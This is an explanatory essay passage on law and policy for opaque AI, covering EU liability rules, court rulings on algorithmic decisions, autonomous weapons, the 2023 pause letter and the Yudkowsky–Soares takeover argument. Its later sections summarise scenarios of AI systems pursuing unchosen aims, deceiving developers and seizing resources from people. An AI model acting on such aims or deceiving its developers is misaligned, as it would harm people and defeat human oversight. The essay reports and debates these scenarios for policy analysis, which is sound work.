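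Against complexity, the draft offered a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. It applied on three conditions:

- The defendant had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

A maker that forgot to file a form with a regulator would not face the presumption in an injury case, because the missing form could hardly have changed what the system did. The maker or user of a high-risk system could also avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise, which gave companies a reason to keep good records.

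Evidence was the weakest part of the European Commission's case. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) acknowledged that no court cases yet showed the problem, because most of the AI systems that might cause it were not on the market. The report instead described a hypothetical cleaning robot that hits a baby's pushchair. The cause might be a vision error, a missing update or an inattentive supervisor, and the family probably could not show which. The example is plausible, but it does not show how often claims fail for this reason.

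### Lobbying and withdrawal

The Commission's consultation on the plan received 233 responses. About three-quarters of those who answered agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case when an AI system is opaque and complex. Among businesses, 41 percent agreed and 28 percent disagreed. Consumer organisations, academics and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses considered it disproportionate. Businesses were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, especially smaller firms, but companies warned against reversing it completely.

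The Commission chose presumptions as the least intrusive option, and put off the question of strict liability until a review five years after the law took effect. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, thought this far too weak. It complained that people would be better protected against a lawnmower that shredded their shoes than against a credit scoring system that discriminated against them, because only the claim over credit scoring would require proof of fault.

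Members of the European Parliament's internal market committee discussed the proposal on January 28, 2025, and Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* called the discussion "rather lively". Two weeks later, the Commission announced in its work programme for the year that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

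That reason matched the mood but was premature, because the Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was leading work on the proposal, had not finished its report. The announcement also came the same day that the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that the EU was giving in to American pressure. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal.

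The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the legal affairs committee, called the history of European technology regulation "a great reversal" and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers had split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. One Green member said "we never call it innovative" if a phone charger explodes in someone's house.

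### The new Product Liability Directive

The law that survived is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces its 1985 product liability directive. Under both directives, a claimant must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A 2018 evaluation found that the old directive worked poorly for digital technology, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023).

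The new directive treats software, including AI software, as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside commercial activity. A maker that still controls its software after the sale is also liable for defects caused by a bad update or by the lack of an update needed for safety. No contract can exclude this liability.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that someone whose AI agent loses their money cannot use the directive to recover it. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI either.

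Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, which should discourage companies from answering a request with millions of pages, a tactic Pasquale described. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company therefore bears the consequences of its secrecy, whereas Loomis bore them when COMPAS's maker was able to keep its formula secret.

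Article 10 also requires a court to presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

Article 10(4) is the provision closest to the black box argument. It applies when, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

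Makers are still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The 2019 experts wanted to abolish the defence for emerging digital technologies. It fails if the defect was discoverable, and testing can reveal a flaw in a neural network without anyone reading the weights, as it did with Pomerleau's driving network. That would count against a developer who argued that nobody can find a flaw among billions of weights.

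Germany is readier for the deadline than Austria. Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until November 12, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a company, so until Austria legislates, its courts can only interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

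Even in countries that are ready, the new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The old ones will govern claims about earlier products for years. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that one day under neither directive. The EU corrected it in May 2026.)

### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read lung scans, and no doctor looks at the scans it marks as normal. It marks one patient's scan as normal, but ten months later another hospital finds a tumour that is visible, in hindsight, on that scan. Her treatment fails. The first hospital had used an older scanner that the software's instructions exclude.

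Suppose also that the maker's own tests show that the network misses 6 of every 100 tumours on approved scanners and 30 of every 100 on the older one. Doctors estimate that of 100 patients like her, prompt treatment cures 60 and treatment ten months later cures 35. Her claim could then go as follows:

| What someone must establish | Ordinary fault claim against the hospital | The same claim under the withdrawn proposal | Claim against the maker under the new directive |
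|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital was careless | Patient proves it | Patient proves it, unless the hospital defies a disclosure order | Not required |
| The software was defective | Not required | Not required | Patient proves it, or the court presumes it |
| The carelessness made the network miss the tumour | Patient proves it | Court presumes it if reasonably likely | Not required |
| The miss cost her a cure | Patient proves it | Patient proves it | Patient proves it, or the court presumes it |

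In the claim against the hospital, carelessness is easy to prove because the staff ignored the instructions. Causation is harder because nobody can say why the network missed this tumour. Even without that explanation, the test results give the claimant strong evidence. If the network would have missed the same 6 tumours on either machine, the older scanner accounts for 24 of the 30 misses, or 80 percent. That may be enough where claimants need only show that causation is more likely than not, but many European courts traditionally demand something close to certainty. In those courts, the withdrawn proposal's presumption would have helped her considerably.

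Late treatment fails for 65 patients in 100, and prompt treatment would have cured 25 of those 65, or 38 percent. The patient therefore probably could not prove that prompt treatment would have cured her, though some countries, including France, compensate people for a lost chance. Even a complete explanation of the network would not reduce this uncertainty, because it is about how the cancer responds to treatment.

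She may do better against the maker, even though the hospital made the more obvious mistake. The maker will point to its instructions, but a court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. If the maker knew that hospitals often kept older scanners, she can argue that the software should have rejected images from them. If the court agrees that this was a defect, it will presume causation, because delayed cancer treatment is the kind of harm a faulty tumour detector typically causes. The maker can cite the 38 percent figure in response, and national courts will have to decide whether that rebuts the presumption.

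Her position is much weaker if the hospital used an approved scanner. In that case, her tumour was one of the 6 in 100 that the network was expected to miss, and nobody was obviously careless. The directive tells courts to consider any failure by a product meant to prevent damage, but one miss doesn't show that a detector is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The withdrawn proposal also would not have helped her if a radiologist had looked at the network's result and agreed with it. The Commission excluded cases in which a person acts on an AI system's advice, reasoning that the victim can trace the harm to that person. This was a mistake, at least for medicine. Knowing which doctor made the decision doesn't show that the doctor was careless, since relying on a tool that is usually right may be reasonable. Opaque networks are also at their most accurate in medical imaging, so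 hospitals have good reason to keep using them there.

### The American comparison

The law professors Mindy Duffourc and Sara Gerke identified this gap in a 2023 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, while the proposals were still before the EU's lawmakers. They warned that patients harmed by some black box medical systems might be unable to win against either the manufacturer or the healthcare provider. The following year, in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, they compared European and American law on such injuries and found that the legal principles and the problems they leave for patients were remarkably similar.

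The procedures differ more. An American patient who gets past the early stages of a lawsuit can already demand the maker's test results through discovery, so a rule like Article 9 would add less in the United States. American civil courts also generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which makes the 80 percent figure more useful there.

However, American law has no general presumption for technically complex products. Its nearest equivalent is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a passer-by, which rarely happens unless someone has been careless. The doctrine would give the patient little help, because even careful radiologists miss tumours.

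### Paying for the doubt

Companies object that presumptions will make them pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose 100 patients sue a manufacturer, and in each case there is a 60 percent chance that a defect caused the injury. If the court demands near certainty, it rejects all 100 claims, and about 60 people go without money they are owed. If it instead applies a presumption the manufacturer cannot rebut, it accepts all 100, and the manufacturer pays about 40 people it did not harm.

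The right to rebut may not help the maker much here. As the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies noted, lawmakers often shift a burden of proof because the victim could not meet it, and the defendant will typically find it no easier to meet. A maker that cannot explain its network's output cannot easily prove that the output did not cause the harm. Still, it makes more sense for the maker to bear the doubt than the patient, because the maker is better placed to run more tests, keep logs and add the cost of claims to its price. The Expert Group also described a compromise, used by some European systems in some cases, in which the defendant pays each claimant in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the example, the maker would pay 60 percent of every claim. The total would be about right, but each claimant would get too much or too little.

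Claimants' advocates, by contrast, complain that the new directive helps too little. A patient must present a plausible case before she can see the manufacturer's evidence, and she then usually needs an expert to interpret it. To use the presumption in Article 10(4), she must persuade the court that proving her case is excessively difficult and that a defect or causal link is likely. The article does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds almost nothing in Ireland, where that is already the standard of proof in civil claims.

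The patient's best evidence was a pair of error rates that the maker already had, and she needed a court order to obtain them. A presumption would have mattered mainly if the maker had never run the tests. Disclosure is therefore the more valuable of the two reforms, and Mondaq's *Defective by design* also calls it the directive's most significant innovation.

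## Bans and limits on particular uses

Easing the burden of proof helps people only after an opaque system has harmed them. Some critics want legal limits that apply earlier. They argue that a public authority may not use a system it cannot explain, because people cannot challenge a decision nobody can explain. European courts have accepted parts of this argument in disputes over farm permits, benefit fraud, air travel and policing, but none of the five best-known rulings imposes a general ban on public authorities using neural networks.

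### What the AI Now Institute wanted to stop

The AI Now Institute, then a research group at New York University, made the best-known demand of this kind in October 2017, when it recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using "black box" systems. Campolo and Crawford, who later criticised talk of AI as magic, co-wrote the report.

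The institute objected to agencies using software, whether bought or written in-house, that nobody had reviewed or validated. At a minimum, it wanted the public to be able to audit, test and review such systems. A neural network that outside auditors had tested thoroughly might meet that minimum even if nobody could explain its individual outputs. COMPAS would not, because its weights were secret, even though its formula was easy to follow. The recommendation therefore addressed secrecy and lack of testing more than complexity, and the first of the European rulings had a similar focus.

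### Nitrogen from Dutch farms

In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, considered a local conservation group's challenge to permits for six livestock farms in the province of Noord-Brabant. The farms gave off ammonia, and its nitrogen settled on protected peat bogs. According to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the province had granted the permits under a national programme that required everyone to use AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on each protected area.

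The results determined whether a project needed a permit. In general, a project needed one if it deposited more than 1 mole of nitrogen per hectare per year, only a notification if it deposited between 0.05 and 1, and neither if it deposited less than 0.05. One poultry farm, with a permit for 30,152 birds, would add up to 1.85 moles per hectare per year to one of the bogs.

AERIUS was not a neural network, and its makers knew how it worked. But the judges wrote that people affected by partly automated decisions might be unable to check the choices, data and assumptions behind them. To those people the programme could be a "black box", which would put them at a disadvantage in court. This is close to Ashby's view that whether something is a black box depends on the observer.

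The Raad van State therefore required the responsible ministers to publish those choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without being asked. It then found gaps in what they had published. For instance, the provinces had estimated what percentage of farms would close and so leave room for others to expand, but nobody had shown where the percentages came from. The ministers also had to release the calculations behind the 0.05 threshold. They had to justify their forecast that nitrogen would keep falling, since the conservationists had pointed out that measured ammonia in the air had stopped falling in 2000.

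The court did not ban AERIUS or suspend the permits, because it thought the ministers could probably repair these defects. In May 2019 it rejected the nitrogen programme as a basis for permits because the programme relied on future benefits to nature that were too uncertain, not because of these defects, and Dutch authorities went on using AERIUS.

### Algorithms that rewrite their own rules

The French Constitutional Council came closer to a ban on opaque systems in 2018. Parliament had passed a data protection law that let authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators led by Bruno Retailleau asked the Council to strike down the provision. They argued that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would give up its power to set the rules, and that nobody could know those rules in advance.

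The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision because of its safeguards. The authority must say that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If the law protects those features as secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who objects can have the decision reconsidered without sole reliance on the algorithm. The law also prohibits fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

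The Council also required an authority to understand its algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. It concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This rule does not apply when an official takes a real part in the decision, so authorities still have considerable room to use self-learning software for advice.

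The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line in June 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains. An EU directive requires airlines to hand over booking data, which national units compare with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the directive but limited its use to what is strictly necessary.

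One of these limits concerned AI. The judges held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. According to the passages quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, they also reasoned that AI may be so opaque that nobody can tell why it flagged a particular passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the match in court.

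Wrong matches were common even without such systems. In 2018 and 2019, officials who checked the matches by hand found that at least five of every six people identified had been matched wrongly. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the scheme's suitability essentially depended on this human check.

The wording of the French and EU limits does not quite fit the reason behind them. A system that revises its own rules is not necessarily hard to explain, and a system that is hard to explain need not revise anything:

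| | Rules stay fixed until someone approves a change | Rules change in use without approval |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the rules | A published points system | A points system that resets its own points every night |
| Nobody can explain the outputs | A neural network with its weights fixed after training | A neural network that keeps training on new cases |

Both courts expressly excluded the systems in the right-hand column, but their concern about explanation applies to the bottom row, which includes fixed neural networks. Developers usually fix a network's weights before release, so a vendor can truthfully say that its product does not learn while in use. That should not be enough, because an authority using a fixed network still could not give the detailed explanation that the French Council requires, and a border official who cannot state a network's criteria can hardly have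 determined them in advance. Neither court ruled on a fixed network, so this is an inference from their reasons.

### SyRI and the secret points system

The day after a Dutch court ruled against a fraud detection system called SyRI, a technology site ran the story as The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020). The government's own description of SyRI was much duller. It combined records from tax offices, benefit agencies and municipalities, drawing on up to 17 categories of data. The ministry awarded points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs, and looked further at anyone whose total reached a cut-off. After a human check, it could issue a "risk report" naming someone as worth investigating. (Officials had called an earlier data-linking project, which ended in 2010, "the black box".)

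The government said that the system was a simple decision tree without deep learning. It would not reveal the signs of fraud or the points, even to the judges, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable for some signs, but telling people that the ministry compares their registered address with their benefit claims might also deter false claims.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion, but they could not tell whether this intrusion was proportionate without seeing the model or having some other safeguard in its place. They also could not tell whether the system was biased against poor people or immigrants, and the government had used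 it only in "problem districts". They ruled this way even though they assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, which they could not check, and the law would have allowed it. They also objected to the amount of data involved and to the lack of independent review before each project.

The words "some other safeguard" suggest that a government could keep a model secret if, for example, an independent body could inspect it. The Hague District Court also refused to order publication of the models, since the claimants could ask for them in a separate procedure. The court declared that the law behind SyRI did not bind the successful claimants or the people they represented, although Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that it had ordered the government to stop using SyRI. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of those claimants.

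### Police searches in Hesse and Hamburg

Police in the German state of Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform based on software from the American company Palantir, to search across previously separate databases in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a law very similar to Hesse's but had not yet applied it. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that both states' rules on using such analysis to prevent future crimes were unconstitutional.

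The main problem in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) was that the laws let the police analyse almost unlimited data by almost any method, without specific signs of a danger to life, liberty or something similarly important. The court held that a search is more intrusive when the software's reasoning is difficult to check. It also considered the error rate, the risk of discrimination and the amount the police can learn about a person. The more intrusive the search, the stronger the grounds the police must have. Opacity therefore raises the standard that the police have to meet, but it does not automatically rule the software out.

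The judges were particularly wary of self-learning systems, which they thought could depart so far from their original programming that the state could no longer supervise them. The police may use such systems only with "special procedural safeguards". The court did not say what these should be, because the complainants had not argued that point well enough for it to be admissible. It also observed that officers can be largely unable to scrutinize even the ordinary, rigidly programmed software they use.

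Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse could keep its own until the end of September 2023 under temporary conditions. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), one condition required police to explain in writing, in each case, what crime they suspected and why the data would help prevent another, which an officer can do without knowing how Palantir's software works.

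The German and Dutch judges looked at what the law allowed as well as the software in use. Hesse could not defend its law by pointing out that the most powerful kinds of analysis were not yet available. This precaution is sensible because a police force can update its software much faster than a court can hear a case. Legislatures can also respond easily, by passing a narrower law and keeping the software.

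### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain practices rather than banning opaque systems outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also prohibits using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

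None of these bans depends on whether anyone can explain the system. A city that used a banned social scoring formula would break the law even if it published every detail of the formula. A hospital may use a network to read scans even though nobody can say why it flagged a particular shadow.

The Act deals with opacity through duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in policing, welfare and border control. Once these duties apply, makers will have to document their systems, build in logs, allow for human oversight and give users enough information to interpret the output. They will not have to explain every weight. (People affected by some decisions will also have a right to an explanation, in addition to their rights under the GDPR.)

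Banning particular uses was a better choice than banning opacity, which would have removed some of the most accurate medical software and allowed a transparent social scoring system. The weakness of this approach is enforcement, because the makers of most high-risk systems for public services will assess their own compliance. The AI Now Institute had wanted outsiders to be able to test these systems.

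### Weapons that nobody can predict

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Autonomous weapons, once switched on, select and strike targets without further human intervention. The committee also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and human supervision.

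For weapons, unpredictability leads fairly directly to the legal conclusion, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks and a commander who does not know what a weapon is likely to hit cannot comply with that rule. Complexity matters less. A landmine is simple and well understood, but the person who lays it does not know whether a soldier or a child will step on it. Someone refused a benefit can use an explanation to appeal, but an explanation given after an attack cannot help the people who were killed.

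The proposal has to specify what users must be able to predict. Suppose that in trials a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one once in every 1,000 encounters in open desert, but 40 times in every 1,000 in a town. Although nobody can predict which lorry it will misidentify, a commander can forecast the overall risk in the desert and has good reason not to use the drone in the town. If the enemy then starts using civilian lorries, the trial results become a poor guide to the risk even in the desert. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate help keep its use close to the conditions of its trials.

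Russia and the United States have long argued that existing law is enough because it already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. American officials add that autonomous weapons could save civilians by being more precise than soldiers. Existing law is enough to condemn the drone in the town. But states review their own weapons, mostly in secret, and a treaty could set common limits before anyone uses them. Some autonomous weapons could be more precise than soldiers, but that doesn't justify allowing a weapon whose precision nobody can predict.

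States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's review conference in Geneva, on November 16–20, 2026, was the obvious occasion to start negotiating one. Before it met, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* whether it would be another missed opportunity.

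Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ran over into Saturday and ended without a decision to negotiate. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

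Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's agreement, but the treaty would not bind Russia. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either earlier treaty.

### The comparison with human officials

People who defend opaque systems often reply that human officials are black boxes too. An official may refuse a permit out of a prejudice she has never noticed, and then record a respectable reason for the refusal. Courts also rely on experts whose judgement they cannot fully follow.

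A court can question officials, and the law makes them give reasons. Those reasons are useful because they commit the authority to something that people can check, even if they don't reveal what the official was really thinking. If a letter says that a woman is losing her benefit because she lives with a partner, she can prove that she lives alone, and a court can cancel the decision whatever the official's private motives were. If the authority can offer only a network's score, she has no factual claim to disprove.

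The answer is weaker when software only chooses whom to investigate. Suppose a city's network picks 600 of 60,000 benefit claimants, and investigators find fraud in 100 of those cases. The city can give those 100 people proper reasons, based on bank records and interviews, but it cannot tell the other 500 why investigators went through their accounts.

But a tax office that audits people at random cannot give them a personal reason either, and few people think random audits are unjust, because everyone is equally likely to be audited. A network's choices are not random, so the city needs another way to show that they are fair. It can begin by counting how many of the 500 innocent people live in each district. If 450 of them live in a district with half of the city's claimants, the city has a disparity to justify, and it can find this without understanding the network.

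Software is also easier to test than an official in one respect, because an examiner can run the same file through a network thousands of times, changing only the claimant's nationality or address. An official would soon notice the pattern and answer more carefully. A court that cannot get reasons from a network can still ask for test results. In the SyRI case, the government supplied neither its model nor any results that the judges could verify.

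The comparison gives less support to autonomous weapons. A military court can question a soldier who has shot a civilian, and the prospect of a trial may make other soldiers more careful, but a drone cannot be tried or deterred. The threat of trial has to deter the commander who launches it, and a prosecutor will usually need to show what that commander knew about how the drone behaved in places like the one where it killed someone.

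## Calls to halt advanced AI, and claims that the problem is solved

Courts and legislatures have mostly limited what people may do with opaque systems, but some critics argue that nobody should build more powerful ones while their makers cannot understand or predict them. Others have told governments that researchers have already solved the black box problem.

### Six months without a bigger model

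The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. By May 5, 27,565 people had signed, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Alan Winfield, the roboticist who had said that nobody should have to tell a judge that a car's behaviour was a mystery. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the total above 30,000.

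Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Labs are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control".
2. Systems that rival people at general tasks could do great harm, from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation.
3. Developers should build powerful AI only when they have good grounds for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the more confidence they need.
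4. Nobody has such grounds for the next generation of systems.
5. Labs should therefore pause, and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts audit.

The third step matters most, because it puts the burden of proof on developers before anyone has been hurt. The letter calls for rules ensuring that systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, and a footnote claims ample legal precedent for this. But its example is an international principle that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier standard to meet. New cars meet it, though no manufacturer could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a new car will never hurt anyone.

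The fourth step does not follow from ignorance alone. Doctors had good reason to trust aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects. But results are a much weaker substitute for understanding when the tolerable risk is tiny. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, an examiner can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If the failure would be a catastrophe, nobody can safely run realistic trials at all. This is the best reason to think a maker's ignorance matters more for very powerful systems than for a drug or a loan model.

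Six months was an odd length for a pause justified by the opacity of neural networks, because the letter gave no reason to think that anyone would be able to explain a large one by then. Its proposals included audits, regulators, liability rules and research funding, most of which governments could set up without such an explanation. No leading lab announced a pause in response.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

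Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, though his colleague Nate Soares did sign. A week later, in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. He and Soares set out the full case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

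Their argument starts from opacity. Developers train an AI system and do not design its parts, so they can neither choose nor check what it ends up aiming at. A system can behave well in training for many reasons, and some of them may stop producing good behaviour once it is far more capable. A system much more intelligent than people, with aims nobody chose, would want resources that people need, and it would win a conflict over them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but this failure would kill everyone, so nobody could correct the mistake.

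In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers have less than a thousandth of that understanding of language models, but admit they did not calculate this figure.

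Deep Blue's engineers understood it well, but they could not predict the moves it would play against Kasparov. If they could have, they could have beaten him themselves. They did know that it would try to win at chess and would do nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's developers cannot make this second kind of prediction. Their complaint is narrower than the letter's, which is that models are unpredictable.

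The supplement also describes a success by Transluce, an independent research lab. Its researchers asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. They looked at which of the model's internal values rose most as it answered, and found some they had linked to dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those values, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program written by a person.

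Better tools of this sort would not be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares. They support research into networks' inner workings and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but they write that seeing what an AI is thinking doesn't automatically let anyone change it as they wish. A lab that found its model planning to deceive people would still have to work out how to build a model that doesn't do this.

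### From ignorance to a ban

The letter and the book share a premise about what developers do not know, and differ on almost everything else:

| | The 2023 letter | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| What developers don't know | How their most powerful models work and what they will do | The same, and above all what the models will aim at |
| What could happen | Harms from propaganda to loss of control | Everyone dies |
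| Whether people could recover | Not discussed | No |
| What should stop | Training of models beyond GPT-4 | Work towards superhuman AI anywhere in the world |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely |

Only the first row is about black boxes. The network in the hospital's drug pump is just as unexplained as a chatbot, but nobody thinks it could end civilisation. To justify a ban, a campaigner also has to show that a system would be powerful enough to do irreversible harm, that the problem would not show up in weaker systems in time, and that governments could enforce the ban in countries that do not want to join it.

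Ignorance about how neural networks work can also weaken the case for a halt. If nobody can predict what a superhuman system will do, it is fair to ask how Yudkowsky and Soares can predict that it will kill everyone. They answer that an outcome can be predictable even when its details are not, just as anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will win. The comparison works only if aims compatible with human survival are as rare among trained systems as winning tickets are in a lottery. That claim about what training tends to produce needs its own evidence. Training differs from a random draw because developers start with human writing and reward the behaviour they want, although they can reward only the behaviour they see.

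An article in Lawfare draws a nearly opposite lesson from the same premise. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI as impossible to understand entirely, and concludes that legislators should be equally humble when they write definitions into law. This is sensible drafting advice, because a definition that fits today's models may not fit next year's. It doesn't settle whether legislators should act, since waiting also requires a guess about what the next models will do.

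### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in technology, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the black box problem had been solved. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm argued that heavy regulation could cause the West to lose its lead over China, and that university researchers depended on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often mention the black box nature of AI, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and claimed that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not say which advances it meant.

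The same sentence appeared in a letter to President Biden. Its signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim at a US Senate forum.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement collects responses from people who study the inside of neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing this work at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Casado admitted when pressed that the statement was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much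 about the issue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

The firm's reference to open-source models suggests that it may have confused access to a model with an understanding of how it works. Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy, but outsiders then have the same unexplained numbers as the company that trained it. Publication is still valuable because outsiders can test the model without asking permission, and the firm could have made that argument without claiming that the problem was solved.

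Even if the claim had been true, it would have given only limited support to the case against regulation. Engineers understand dynamite well, and governments still license the people who use it. A full understanding of AI models would also have made it harder for the companies Andreessen Horowitz invests in to defend themselves in court, because a maker that can explain everything its product does will struggle to argue that an injury was unforeseeable.

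There is no good evidence that the sentence changed any policy. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee concluded that the British government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to opportunities. But it also wanted the government to deal with near-term risks, and warned of a "real and growing" danger that large companies would capture their regulators. Its members could have reached all these conclusions without believing that the black box problem had been solved.

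### White boxes

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more careful argument in their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do to a brain. Parents and dog trainers have to influence behaviour from outside, with rewards and punishments, yet they usually succeed. A developer can calculate how each weight contributed to an error and adjust all of them directly, so Belrose and Pope expected AI to be easier to control than a child or a pet. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent.

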